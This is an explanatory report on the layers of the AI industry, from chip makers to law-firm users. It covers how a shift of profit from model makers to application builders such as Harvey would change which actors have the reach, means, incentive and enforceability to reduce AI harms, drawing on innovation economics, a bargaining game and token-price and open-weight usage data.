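# Where safety leverage sits if value moves from AI model makers to application builders

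## What are the layers of the AI business, and what is safety leverage?

A general-purpose AI model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text and other data, that can answer questions, write and carry out tasks in almost any field. Model makers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, train these models. Application builders make products on top of them, such as research tools for lawyers or chatbots for a bank's customers. There are a handful of leading model makers and many thousands of application builders. Customers' money passes through both, and nobody yet knows which will keep most of it. This matters for safety because if application builders keep most of the profit, control over how AI behaves may move to them or stay with the model makers, and a law aimed at one group may do little about harm that arises in the other.

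### From chips to users

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) divides the AI business into seven kinds of actor, from the suppliers of computing power to the user. The chain below adds gateways and the organisations that buy AI products for their staff, which the paper does not list separately.

| Layer | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Designs the processors on which models train and run | Nvidia |
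| Cloud | Rents out computers | Amazon Web Services |
| Data provider | Supplies text, expert answers and grading for training | Scale AI |
| Model maker | Trains a general-purpose model | Anthropic |
| Host | Runs models for others, or distributes them for download | Hugging Face |
| Gateway | Passes requests to one of many models and bills for them | OpenRouter |
| Application builder | Makes a product for users on top of a model | Harvey |
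| App store or marketplace | Distributes finished products | Apple |
| Deployer | Puts an AI product to use in its own work | A&O Shearman, a law firm |
| User | Makes the request | A lawyer at the firm |

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, add one more figure at the far end, the recipient, who experiences what the AI does without having any part in producing it. The recipient could be the other side in a lawsuit, for example. The EU's AI Act uses "deployer" to mean the organisation that puts a system to use, while Reed and colleagues use it for the company in the middle that adapts a model.

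That middle layer is crowded. Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 client organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. By early 2025, Hugging Face held more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently altered versions of others. Williams and colleagues attribute the growth partly to the fact that adapting a model takes far less capital than training one.

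The largest companies occupy several layers at once. OpenAI trains the GPT models, sells access to them, and runs the ChatGPT app and a store for versions of it that other people make. It also began offering a legal configuration of its GPT-6 Astra model both to law firms and to Harvey and Legora, two software companies that serve those firms (OpenAI, *Introducing Astra for Law*, 2026). *Yesterday Came OpenAI’s Launch Into Legal, Now Come the Litany* (Ambrogi, 2026) reports that the launch also included 26 plugins that connect legal vendors' products to ChatGPT.

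Anthropic trains Claude and runs the Claude app. In May 2026 it released 12 plugins of its own for fields such as corporate and employment law. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pushes Deeper Into Legal Work With Claude Updates* (2026) interpreted this as a bid to become a major direct provider of legal technology. But Anthropic also distributes Harvey. According to Anthropic's *Legal AI platform*, a customer that has already committed money to Anthropic can spend it on Harvey through the Claude Marketplace. Google works in the most layers of the business. It designs AI chips, rents out cloud computers, trains the Gemini models and runs the Gemini app.

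### Renting a model or downloading one

A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through its maker or a licensed host. Application builders must rent access to it, and their products send each request to the model over a paid connection called an API (application programming interface). The Illinois ARDC, which regulates lawyers in that state, gives the example of a PDF program with a button that summarises documents. The lawyer sees the PDF program's brand, but another company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, usually manages the model behind the button.

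Rent is charged by the token, a small piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.1 at $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output. At those rates, reading a 200,000-token case file costs $2.00 and writing a 5,000-token memo costs $0.25. Checking a company's papers before a merger can involve 80 million tokens of documents, by Harvey's count, and reading them all once would cost $800 before any discount.

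The alternative is an open-weight model. Anyone can download, run and modify its weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds. The builder then pays for computers instead of paying the maker a fee per token.

Builders can change what a model does by fine-tuning it, or training it further for a particular task or behaviour. In 2026 Harvey fine-tuned Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to make a model called Tenet. Harvey prepared about 1,750 practice tasks, each with a short instruction like one a law partner might give, a folder of client documents and a marking scheme. The model attempted each task several times, a second AI model marked the attempts, and the training adjusted the first model's weights to favour what scored well. The work used roughly 150 Nvidia processors for two months, a small effort compared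 with training a leading model from scratch. On held-out tasks from Harvey's own benchmark, Tenet completed almost twice as many as the original Kimi K3, a gain of 9 percentage points. This implies that Tenet still fell short on something in about four tasks out of five.

A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and permissions. It turns the model into an agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps. The harness's effect can be separate from that of fine-tuning. On Harvey's merger-review test, no model in a standard set-up met more than 43.8% of the marking criteria. One open-weight model reached 46.1% with a new harness that let it search the files with code and hand parts of the reading to helper models. Fine-tuning the model inside that harness raised its score to 60.1%.

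### One request through a legal product

Suppose a lawyer asks Harvey whether a client's supply contract allows the client to stop deliveries. Harvey's software breaks the request into sub-tasks, selects a model for each and combines the outputs. In May 2026, the models on its list came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Harvey (2026). Harvey also performs the functions of a gateway in-house. It says its routing software checks which copies of a model are responding reliably and counts the prompt's tokens against a quota.

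The request may go to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI trained, or to Tenet. Moonshot did most of Tenet's training, and Harvey did the last part with the computing firm Fireworks.

Several parties write the instructions, and a bad answer could start with any of them. The model maker's training fixes general habits, such as what the model refuses to do. Harvey's harness adds the tools and frames the task. The law firm's administrators decide which models its lawyers may use and can have Harvey disable a provider. The lawyer can also store standing preferences. OpenAI's *Harvey turns legal context into stronger drafts with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions preferences for numbered lists and for EDGAR, the US database of company filings, as a source.

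Access to the log of the lawyer's questions and the answers depends on the model. According to Microsoft, Harvey stores its customers' data on Microsoft's cloud, under encryption keys that the customers can hold themselves. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises eligible API customers that the company keeps neither prompts nor answers after processing a request. OpenAI's staff receive only automated signals of possible misuse, with an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse.

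Anthropic handles its strongest models differently. Harvey's *Extended AI Features* (2026) warns law firms that if they switch on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic will keep the content for 30 days, and approved reviewers may read it if automated checks flag it for serious harm. The stated reason is that some attacks become visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies the rule wherever the company offers these models, including on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. Anthropic has since allowed eligible customers a temporary exemption, which some products built on Claude can pass on to their own clients, but its automated safety checks still run on all traffic. With Tenet, Moonshot has no connection to a downloaded copy, so Harvey and whoever runs the computers hold the record.

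Money flows the other way, from the law firm to Harvey, then to OpenAI or Anthropic for tokens, and then to chip and cloud companies. The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here* describes each rented call as an invoice from a rival, and points out that one of these rivals, OpenAI, owns part of Harvey. Tenet removes these invoices, but Harvey may still have to pay a model maker, because Moonshot's licence requires a separate agreement from companies that offer its model as a service and have revenue above $20 million a year.

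### Value, revenue, profit and control

People often use "value" for four things that can sit in different places. The value created for users is what the product is worth to them, such as the hours a lawyer saves. Much of it may never reach a seller of AI, because the law firm may keep it or pass it on in lower fees. Revenue is what customers pay. Ambrogi (2026), in *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation*, reported that Harvey had passed $400 million in annual recurring revenue, from more than 3,000 customers.

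Profit is what remains after all costs, and neither that figure nor the valuation measures it. Gross margin is a useful intermediate measure. It is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, which here is mostly computing or model fees. A builder that collects $100 from a law firm and spends $40 on tokens and computing has a gross margin of 60%. Salaries, research and marketing come out of the remaining $60, so a company can have a high gross margin and still lose money.

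Control over behaviour is the power to decide what the AI will and will not do, and it doesn't necessarily move when profit does. Axios reported that Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with a 75% cut in the charge for material the model has already processed. Such a cut raises gross margin for a builder that keeps its own prices the same, but it doesn't change Anthropic's control over the model. The 30-day rule gave Anthropic more oversight of what customers did without changing what they paid per token. With Tenet, money and control move together, because Harvey saves the fee and also gets to train the model.

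### Four tests of safety leverage

Safety leverage is how much a given effort by an actor, or a given rule upon it, reduces the risk of harm from AI. It depends on four things:

1. Reach: how many uses of AI can the actor affect?
2. Means: does it have the technical ability to prevent or stop the harm, and enough knowledge to do so?
3. Incentive: does it gain by acting, or lose by failing to?
4. Enforceability: can a regulator or a court find the actor, check what it does and make it comply?

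The maker of a closed model has far more reach than an application builder. One change to Claude affects every product that uses it, while a change by Harvey affects only Harvey's customers. But a raw count of uses can mislead, because three thousand legal customers account for a tiny part of the world's AI use but probably a large part of the use in which an invented precedent could end up before a judge. The maker of an open-weight model has wide reach until release and very little afterwards, because it cannot change the copies others have downloaded.

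The means to prevent harm are divided along the chain. Reed and colleagues observe that a model's developer knows its limits and typical failures but not what people will use it for. The user knows the purpose but may never hear of the failures, and the company in between, which does the customising, is often smaller and less expert than the developer. They cite the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, who argue that it makes sense to hold someone accountable only if that person has knowledge and control at the same time. No company in the legal example meets that standard for every kind of harm, so the test has to be applied separately to each kind, such as a made-up citation or help with a cyberattack.

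The dispute over logs shows why incentive needs its own test. Anthropic plainly had the means to keep records for 30 days. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, many businesses then declined to use Fable 5, and Anthropic conceded in a risk report that the 30-day rule could hurt its business if rivals did not adopt it too. OpenAI reaffirmed zero retention. Anthropic next turned to a system, described in its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, that stores the monitoring records in cloud space the customer controls. This system may catch misuse just as well, but neither company has published enough detail for outsiders to judge.

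How easily a regulator can enforce rules depends on how many companies they cover, how large those companies are and where they are based. A few large model makers are much easier to monitor than thousands of builders. Williams and colleagues note that builders range from individuals to multinationals and include some with bad intentions. But the advantage of regulating model makers can disappear if they are abroad. Under EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the new version as its provider only if the change is large. The indicative threshold is about a third of the computation used to train the original model. The Next Web judges that Tenet almost certainly falls well below that, which leaves most of the duties with the original model's provider in Beijing.

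An actor without means has no leverage, however many uses it touches, so the tests cannot simply be added up. But incentive and enforceability can partly replace each other. A company that profits from being careful needs little compulsion, and a rule that binds all competitors can make a costly precaution bearable.

### What changes if profit moves

If profit moves to application builders, which of the four tests change at each layer depends largely on how it moves. Model makers might cut their prices until renting out a model earns them almost nothing. Every request would still pass through their systems, so they would keep their reach and their means of control. Their incentive would be in doubt, because a company with thin margins might stop paying for safety research or avoid imposing rules that its customers dislike. Builders might instead leave for open-weight models, as Harvey has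 begun to do. An application builder could report the same rise in gross margin in both cases, but in the second the model maker also loses the ability to see and refuse requests.

Profit gives application builders money for safety staff and assets that a court can seize, which should help with incentive and enforceability. Profit alone does not give them means, because a builder that rents a closed model can rewrite its own harness and filter the model's answers but can retrain the model only as far as its maker permits. A builder's reach depends on whether profit collects in a few large firms or spreads over thousands of small ones.

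Hosts and clouds could become more important even if they earn no more, because a downloaded model still has to run on somebody's computers. A shift of profit between chip makers' customers changes little for chip makers on any of the four tests, because they sell to whoever is buying. A deployer, such as a law firm, has the narrowest reach. It owes its clients the same duties whoever made the model, and it may be the only party that knows what the model's answer will be used for.

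## What does economics predict about which layer keeps the profit?

Inventors often earn little from what they invent, and economists have spent decades working out who earns the rest. Their theories are based on the scanner, mainframe and phone industries. Applied to AI, the theories do not all predict that the same layer will keep the profit, because they differ on what will be scarce.

### Who owns the things an invention needs

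Teece (1986) argued in *Profiting from technological innovation* that when an invention is easy to copy, the profit may go to the owners of "complementary assets" rather than to the inventor. These assets are the other things customers need before the invention is useful to them, such as manufacturing, distribution, training and repair.

In a revised version, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, Teece's main example is the CAT scanner. The British company EMI brought it to the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed training and servicing that EMI couldn't supply, and competitors could take the machine apart and copy its main features. General Electric and Technicare already sold and serviced medical equipment. EMI lost the lead within six years and left the business within eight, although one of its engineers shared a Nobel Prize for the invention.

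Complementary assets give their owners this power when the assets are specialised and hard to find elsewhere. Many factories can make running shoes, by contrast, so the designer of a new shoe can shop around. Companies in an industry compete on design until one design wins. They then compete on price, and access to distribution and low-cost production starts to decide who profits.

The personal computer is a harder test. Teece, writing in the mid-1980s, credited the IBM PC's success to complementary assets. Its technology was ordinary, but IBM had a trusted name and access to shops, and by mid-1983 other companies had made at least 3,000 hardware and software products for it. IBM's advantage didn't last, though. It had bought the processor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft. According to Christensen, Raynor and Verlinden in *Skate to Where the Money Will Be*, these two companies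 went on to take most of the computer industry's profits. This outcome fits Teece's theory better than his own reading of the case does, because shops could sell other manufacturers' copies of the PC, but every copy needed the same operating system.

Closed AI models resemble another of Teece's examples, the petrochemical catalyst. The inventor of a chemical process licenses it to other companies but keeps supplying the catalyst, because analysing its structure does not reveal how to produce it. A licensee that breaks the terms loses its supply. The maker of a closed model similarly sells answers by the token and never hands over the model. This protects the model itself but does not stop competitors from building one as good. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, counted 16 labs whose models had overtaken the original GPT-4 on a public leaderboard by November 2024, about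 20 months after OpenAI released it.

If rivals can match a model that quickly, Teece's theory predicts that profit will go to whoever owns the scarce complements. Some of these belong to application builders. Gans, in *Is market power in AI inevitable?*, separates the market for training data from the market for input data, the material a model works on when it answers. A law firm's contracts are input data, and a builder with permission to use them has a complement that a model maker may lack. Computing power is also a complement, but neither builders nor most model makers own much of it.

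The outlook for model makers is worse if AI behaves like earlier technologies with uses across the economy. *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy* (Teece, 2018) found that the pioneers of such technologies usually keep a tiny fraction of the value. Pilkington's float process had cut the cost of making flat glass by about 75% by 1974, yet the company licensed it for 6% of revenue. Pilkington could not build factories worldwide, so it could not credibly threaten to keep the process to itself. Such pioneers also sell to other businesses, which makes it hard to charge each customer what the technology is worth to that customer.

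OpenAI is better placed than Pilkington was because it already sells ChatGPT directly to the public. But its pricing to builders is cruder. Pilkington's royalty rose with its licensees' revenue, while OpenAI charges builders the same price per token whether the model is reviewing a billion-dollar merger or writing a birthday poem.

### Profit next to the standardised part

In a 2004 talk transcribed in Asymco's *Ten years ago* (2014), the Harvard business scholar Clayton Christensen explained how he tried to predict when profit would move. As long as a product isn't good enough for its customers, the company that designs all the parts together has the advantage, because standard connections between parts reduce performance somewhat. IBM, for example, had 70% of the market and 95% of the profit in the early years of computing.

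Eventually the product becomes better than most customers need. They stop paying extra for improvements and start to care about speed, choice and price. Manufacturers then assemble the product from standard parts, so no manufacturer can do much that the others can't. The profit moves to whichever neighbouring part still limits performance. In personal computers, it moved to the processor and the operating system.

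Profit can also move towards the customer. Christensen's example was Linux, a free operating system that anyone could alter to suit the program running on it. Google ran its search engine on Linux and made its money from search. Many people who expect profit to move to application builders have something similar in mind, with AI models in the place of Linux. But if models become standardised, the chip makers that supply model makers could gain as much as application builders do. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from early 2024 that Nvidia controlled 98% of the market for the processors used in AI data centres.

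Christensen's forecast for phones shows how hard the theory is to apply in advance. He expected ordinary handsets to become standardised and profits to move to the suppliers behind them. In the same talk, he said that a device like the BlackBerry was not yet good enough and so still needed a tightly integrated design. The smartphone was both kinds of device. According to Teece, Google subsidised the technology that other companies used and profited from advertising, while Apple profited from its own devices and from a share of what apps earned. Christensen's forecast fits Google's side of the market fairly well but not Apple's. The theory depends on knowing when a product is good enough, and a new use can quickly raise that standard.

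The same problem is more pronounced in AI, because one model can be more than good enough to summarise an email but far from good enough to review a merger. Harvey got its best result on merger review by fine-tuning a model inside a new harness. By Christensen's reasoning, work like that should favour a company that controls both the model and the harness, whichever it started with.

The comparison with software fails most clearly on cost. Another copy of Windows or Linux costs almost nothing to make, but every answer from an AI model uses computing power, which costs money even when the model's weights are free.

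This changes what companies can do at both layers. Christensen told his audience that Nokia could almost give away its phone operating system to protect its profits on handsets. But a closed-model maker that gave away its answers would lose money on every one. A builder that charges a flat subscription loses money on its heaviest users unless its price allows for them. However the model maker and the builder divide the revenue, part of it has to go to whoever owns the computers.

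### When the supplier becomes a competitor

A platform is a product on which other companies build their own products. Its owner sets the terms of access, can often see which products sell, and can then sell its own versions. Teece similarly warned inventors that a partner may learn their technology and become a better-placed competitor. In AI, the application builder is at greater risk because it depends on the model maker for its most important input.

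Platform owners have reasons not to copy the products that other companies build on their platforms. Those products attract customers, and the companies that make them may leave if they expect the owner to copy whatever succeeds. An owner can also gain by encouraging these companies to compete with each other, so that none becomes indispensable.

A model maker's entry into applications can also benefit customers. If a model maker and a builder each have market power and each add a profit margin, the final price may be higher than a single company would choose. But control over access lets the model maker favor some companies over others. Korinek and Vipra note that OpenAI gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4, which put them ahead of their competitors.

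Apple has sold its own music service on the iPhone since 2015, in competition with Spotify, and has also charged commission on subscriptions bought inside apps. Spotify still kept more subscribers than Apple. Spotify's customers could subscribe on its website and listen on Android phones and computers, so Apple never controlled the only way to reach them.

An AI builder may be freer than Spotify to switch suppliers. Harvey can send a request to another company's model, but an iPhone app cannot replace the operating system it runs on. The builder is more exposed on cost, however. Spotify does not stream its music from Apple's computers, while a builder that rents a model may have a competitor setting the price of its largest direct expense.

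Price competition between models gives model makers a stronger reason to move into applications, so cheap models would not necessarily protect builders. Suppose, for illustration, that customers pay $100 for a product whose tokens cost the model maker $20 to produce. If the maker can charge a builder $60 for those tokens, it gives up $40 of profit each time its own product replaces the builder's. If competition from other models pushes the token price down to $21, the maker gives up only $1.

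### How many model makers can survive?

When companies sell nearly the same thing, each can win customers by charging slightly less than the others, which pushes the price down until it barely covers the cost of serving one more customer. Economists call this Bertrand competition. Korinek and Vipra thought the market for leading models was close to it in late 2024. On the leaderboard they used, people comparing answers from the top model and the fourth-ranked one would prefer the top model's only about 58% of the time. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

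At such prices a model maker cannot recover the cost of training. One estimate put the computing cost of training Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 at $130 million, and spending on computing for leading models had been roughly tripling every year. Adapting a finished model costs far less, and one model can serve many industries, so large producers have an advantage. As the cost of entry rises, the market can support fewer producers unless it grows just as quickly.

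Korinek and Vipra compare this with the online platforms of the early 2000s, many of which lost money for years before a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a social network becomes more useful as other people join, while a chatbot user gains little directly from other users. Data from users can improve a model, but this helps the leader less if each extra batch adds less than the one before.

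They also describe a force that the older platforms lacked. A lab with a better model can use it to build the next one faster, so its lead may keep growing. If that happens, model makers could regain the power to charge high prices, even after years of low ones. High margins at application builders during a price war are therefore weak evidence that value has moved to them permanently.

### A bargaining game

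None of this explains how a model maker and a builder would divide the revenue from a single product. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) models this as a game between a generalist, which makes a general-purpose model, and a specialist, which adapts it to one field. The two first agree on how to share the revenue. The generalist then decides how much to invest in the base model, and after that the specialist decides how much to spend on improving it. In the game, better performance brings in more revenue, but each improvement costs more than the last.

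Each company anticipates what the other will do, so solving the game means starting with the last decision and working backwards. In an example with invented numbers, revenue equals the performance of the final product. The model maker takes a share d of revenue and pays a²/4 to reach a base performance of a. The specialist pays x² to improve performance by x, so the final performance is a + x.

1. The specialist keeps 1 − d of any extra revenue, while a little more improvement costs it 2x per unit. It stops where the two are equal, at x = (1 − d)/2. The quality of the base model makes no difference to this choice.
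2. The model maker keeps d of any extra revenue, and a little more base performance costs it a/2 per unit. It stops at a = 2d.
3. Revenue is therefore 0.5 + 1.5d. After costs, the specialist earns 0.25 + 1.5d − 1.75d² and the model maker earns 0.5d + 0.5d².

The specialist earns more as it gives the model maker a larger share of the revenue, up to about 43%, because a smaller share would leave the specialist with a much weaker model to work on. Laufer and colleagues find more generally that even a company that could dictate the terms may do better by sharing revenue.

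The model maker always wants a larger share, but the specialist's alternative to a deal limits how large that share can be. Laufer and colleagues normally assume that neither side earns anything without a deal. Suppose instead that the specialist can build a product alone. It would choose x = 0.5 and earn 0.25, so it would accept a deal that gives the model maker any share up to about 86%. A free open-weight model improves the specialist's alternative because the specialist can build on it and keep all the revenue.

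| Performance of free model | Specialist's earnings without a deal | Model maker's highest possible share | Model maker's earnings at that share | Performance of final product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No free model | 0.25 | 86% | 0.80 | 1.79 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 54% | 0.41 | 1.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | No deal | 0 | 1.00 |

A free model can sharply reduce the model maker's earnings even if it is much worse than the paid one. At a 54% share, the model maker would build a base model with a performance of 1.08, more than three times that of the free model, yet the free model still cuts the model maker's maximum earnings by about half. Once the free model's performance passes about 0.32, no revenue share satisfies the specialist. Customers also get a worse final product, because a model maker with a smaller share invests less. The next section covers how many builders actually switch to open-weight models.

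The deal collapses only if revenue sharing is the one thing the companies can bargain over. With a free model at 0.5, the specialist earns 0.75 and the model maker earns nothing. If they worked together and the model maker took 80% of revenue, they would earn 1.05 in total, and the specialist would get 0.33 of that. Both would be better off if the model maker then paid the specialist slightly more than 0.42. In practice, a discount or free computing credits might serve the same purpose.

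The game gives a range of possible deals but doesn't determine which one the companies reach. Laufer and colleagues compare several rules for choosing a deal. One rule, which makes the worse-off company as well off as possible, would give the model maker about 62% of revenue in the example if neither company could earn anything alone. They offer these rules as standards for dividing the gains, not as predictions of what companies will do.

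The game also extends to many specialists, which fall into three groups. Contributors pay to improve the model, free-riders sell it as it is, and abstainers stay out. A specialist free-rides if the product already covers its costs but improving it further would cost more than it brought in. Having many specialists weakens each one's bargaining position, because a lone specialist can stop the technology from being made by walking away, while one among hundreds can only reduce the number of fields the technology reaches. By this logic, a few large application builders would get better terms than thousands of small ones.

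The game leaves out several things that matter in AI. It has only one generalist, so model makers do not compete on price, and the generalist cannot launch its own product. The companies also cannot renegotiate after they invest, whereas in practice a builder that has designed its product around one model may face a price rise, and a model maker may lose a large customer after paying for training.

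The game also assumes that builders pay a share of revenue, when they usually pay by the token, and it leaves out the cost of serving each use. Leaving out that cost makes the model maker's position look better than it is. If serving customers cost 20% of revenue and the model maker paid for it, a 54% share would give it only as much reason to invest as a 34% share does in the example, and its base model would fall from 1.08 to 0.68.

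Finally, performance in the game is a single number, and increasing it always raises revenue. A change that made the product both more useful and more dangerous would count as pure gain, because neither company pays for harm to others. A later version of the game, covered in the section on regulation, adds a safety regulator.

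## Are AI models becoming interchangeable and cheap?

The price of a fixed level of AI ability has fallen about sixtyfold in under four years, yet businesses spend far more on AI than they did when tokens were expensive. Both trends affect the bargain between model makers and application builders. In the bargaining game above, a free model less than a third as good as the paid one halved the model maker's earnings. In practice, the pressure on model makers depends on how good the cheap models are and how readily builders switch to them.

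### Cheaper tokens and larger bills

According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the list price of the cheapest model that performs about as well as OpenAI's original GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or roughly threefold each year. Model makers have also cut the prices of particular models. Anthropic reduced the price of Opus by 67% in late 2025, according to the data company YipitData. Tunguz's *A Change in AI Strategy* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of Luna, one of its cheaper models, by more than 80%.

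New top models still launch at high prices. GPT-6 Astra cost twice as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol when it reached the gateway run by Vercel, a web-hosting company, in September 2026. Even so, two days later it accounted for a third of all spending on OpenAI's models there, according to Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. Open-weight models can become more expensive too. In August DeepSeek raised its list price for output by 2.3 to 4.6 times, the first such rise Mozilla recorded for an open model.

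The average price customers pay can fall even if no seller cuts a price. Suppose a company sends half its tokens to a model that costs $5 per million and half to one that costs $0.50. It pays $2.75 per million on average. If it sends only 20% to the more expensive model, it pays $1.40, about half as much. Something like this happened on Vercel's gateway in July, when the average price per token fell 13.6%. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) attributes the entire fall to customers' choice of models. With June's mix of models, the average would have stayed about flat.

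The same caution applies to data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform. Fortune (2026) reported in September that US businesses on Ramp were paying $0.68 per million tokens, down 41% from a peak of $1.15 in March. But the most advanced models' share of use had fallen from 53% in early August to 45% by September, so some of the saving probably came from businesses switching to cheaper models.

Price per token is also a poor guide to the price of a task, because the number of tokens used varies so much. If a chatbot answers a question with 2,000 tokens at $10 per million, the answer costs two cents. If an agent uses two million tokens on the same question at $1 per million, the answer costs $2, which is 100 times as much even though the token price is 90% lower.

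Agents use a lot of tokens in practice. Vercel found that requests to Kimi K3, a model built for long tasks, used about twelve times as many tokens as requests to its predecessor. According to Host Hunters' copy of Vercel's June report, just under a quarter of requests on Vercel's gateway in May ended with the model calling a tool, such as a search engine, but those requests accounted for well over half of all tokens. So the average request ending in a tool call must have used more than three times as many tokens as the average for other requests.

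A model that charges more per token can still cost less per task if it uses fewer tokens. According to the design company ZURB, OpenAI claimed that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Claude Fable 5 on a coding index with less than half the tokens and at about a third less cost. If both figures count the same tokens, Sol cost more per token on average. Gateways record requests, not completed tasks, so their data can't show how the price of finished work has changed. Databricks, which sells data software, publishes the cost of completed coding tasks, but only on a benchmark drawn from its own engineers' work.

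Total spending rose steeply while tokens became cheaper. Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* says that businesses' average monthly spending on tokens rose 13-fold between January 2025 and January 2026. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months. Fortune (2026) reported in June that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, and quoted an economist who compared this to the Jevons paradox. In 1865 William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased coal consumption, because people found so many more uses for steam.

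By autumn the effect had weakened. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, by Ramp's economist Kharazian (2026), found that the average price per token fell 21% in a month while AI spending rose only 1.65%. If the two figures cover the same purchases, model makers supplied businesses with about 29% more tokens for almost the same revenue. The effect on their profit depends partly on how fast the cost of running models falls.

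### How many builders use open-weight models?

Several companies publish figures on open-weight use. They sample different customers and give very different answers.

| Dataset | What it samples | Open-weight use |
|---|---|---|
| Vercel, via Kitson | Requests from apps whose developers use its gateway | 13% of tokens in April 2026, 56% in August |
| OpenRouter, via Mozilla | Requests from developers who buy many models through one broker | Eight of the ten models with the most tokens in August |
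| Mozilla's survey | About 1,400 developers | 79% use open models, 71% closed ones, 50% both |

Vercel's share has kept rising. heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) reported in October that it had passed 70% for the first time. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) put the April share at 11%, but that figure differs between editions, and the report warned that Vercel may revise past months.

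Much of the early growth came from one company and one kind of product. DeepSeek's share of Vercel's tokens rose from under 1% in April to a quarter in July, while Google's fell from nearly 40% to 11%. Vercel says the reversal occurred mainly in consumer-facing work, such as personal assistants. In June, open-weight models processed 29% of tokens, but only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran one in a live product. So most of that volume must have come from a fairly small number of heavy users or from customers outside the enterprise group.

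OpenRouter's traffic has grown even faster. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November, up from about 7 trillion in the same week a year earlier. Six of the top nine models were made by Chinese companies and processed 111 trillion tokens, while the other three were American and processed 19 trillion. A model's nationality is only a rough guide to whether its weights are open, because not every Chinese model is available for download.

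Data from gateways such as OpenRouter and Vercel's almost certainly overstate open-weight models' share of the whole market. A gateway is most useful to a company that wants to switch between models, while one that has settled on Claude or GPT can buy directly from the maker or through a cloud. OpenRouter's customers are also unusually sensitive to price. Sacra's *AI Gateway Market Splits Into Three* describes its typical customer as a developer who wants the cheapest useful model from a very long list, and YipitData found that OpenRouter's users moved to cheaper models much faster than other customers.

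Gateways miss a very large amount of traffic. The venture capital firm a16z noted in late 2025 that OpenRouter was processing just over 1 trillion tokens a day, while OpenAI's API alone averaged about 8.6 trillion. Neither figure includes ChatGPT conversations. If, for illustration, gateways carried a tenth of all tokens, and open-weight models had 56% of gateway traffic but 10% of the rest, open-weight models would have about 15% of the whole market.

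Gateway data also misses some use of open models. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers doesn't need a gateway, so its use isn't counted. Vercel's volume figures also cover only four open-weight makers (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai), which excludes models such as Google's Gemma. These gaps are probably smaller than the uncounted direct traffic to closed models, but nobody publishes data to confirm this.

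Databricks also tracks the open-weight share of requests to the models it hosts. Its sample of thousands of enterprises that use its gateway may better represent typical large companies. But this share excludes requests that Databricks forwards to outside providers. Those requests probably go mostly to closed models, so Databricks may overstate the open-weight share too.

The publishers also have a stake in these findings. Vercel and OpenRouter benefit if customers believe they need many models, and Mozilla campaigns for open technology. Mozilla does publish results that are awkward for its cause, such as its survey finding that open models reached live products 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Developers most often named the cost of computing as an obstacle (27%), followed by security, privacy and compliance (26%). Only 17% said the models weren't good enough. If that is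 right, a host or gateway that runs open models for builders could remove many of the obstacles that builders still face.

### What a closed token costs

In August, open-weight models processed 56% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway but accounted for only 14% of spending. Closed models processed the other 44% and accounted for 86% of spending. Dividing each group's share of spending by its share of tokens shows that a closed token cost about 7.8 times as much as an open one on average. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports the same ratio.

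This ratio compares purchases of different kinds of models. Most of the eightfold difference comes from customers using small, cheap open-weight models in very large volumes. The price gap is typically much smaller between models of similar ability. Tunguz (2026) calculated in July that the median open model near the frontier cost about 15% less than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, although the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, cost about 90% less.

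Closed models differ from each other at least as much. In the first half of September, Astra and Sol accounted for 27% of OpenAI's tokens on the gateway and 71% of the spending, according to Kitson. OpenAI's cheap models, Luna and Nano, processed more than twice as many tokens for a ninth of the money, so their average token was at least 18 times cheaper. A builder can therefore cut its bill drastically by switching to a cheaper OpenAI model, and OpenAI still receives every request.

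Anthropic took 64% of all spending on the gateway in August, which was about three quarters of spending on closed models. It has taken at least 61% every month since December 2025. Vercel values every request at list price, but large customers often negotiate discounts, so Anthropic's share of actual spending may be lower.

Reach, the first test of safety leverage, also depends on whether it is measured in tokens or spending. A safety rule that bound only the makers of closed models would have covered 86% of the spending on Vercel's gateway in August but only 44% of the tokens.

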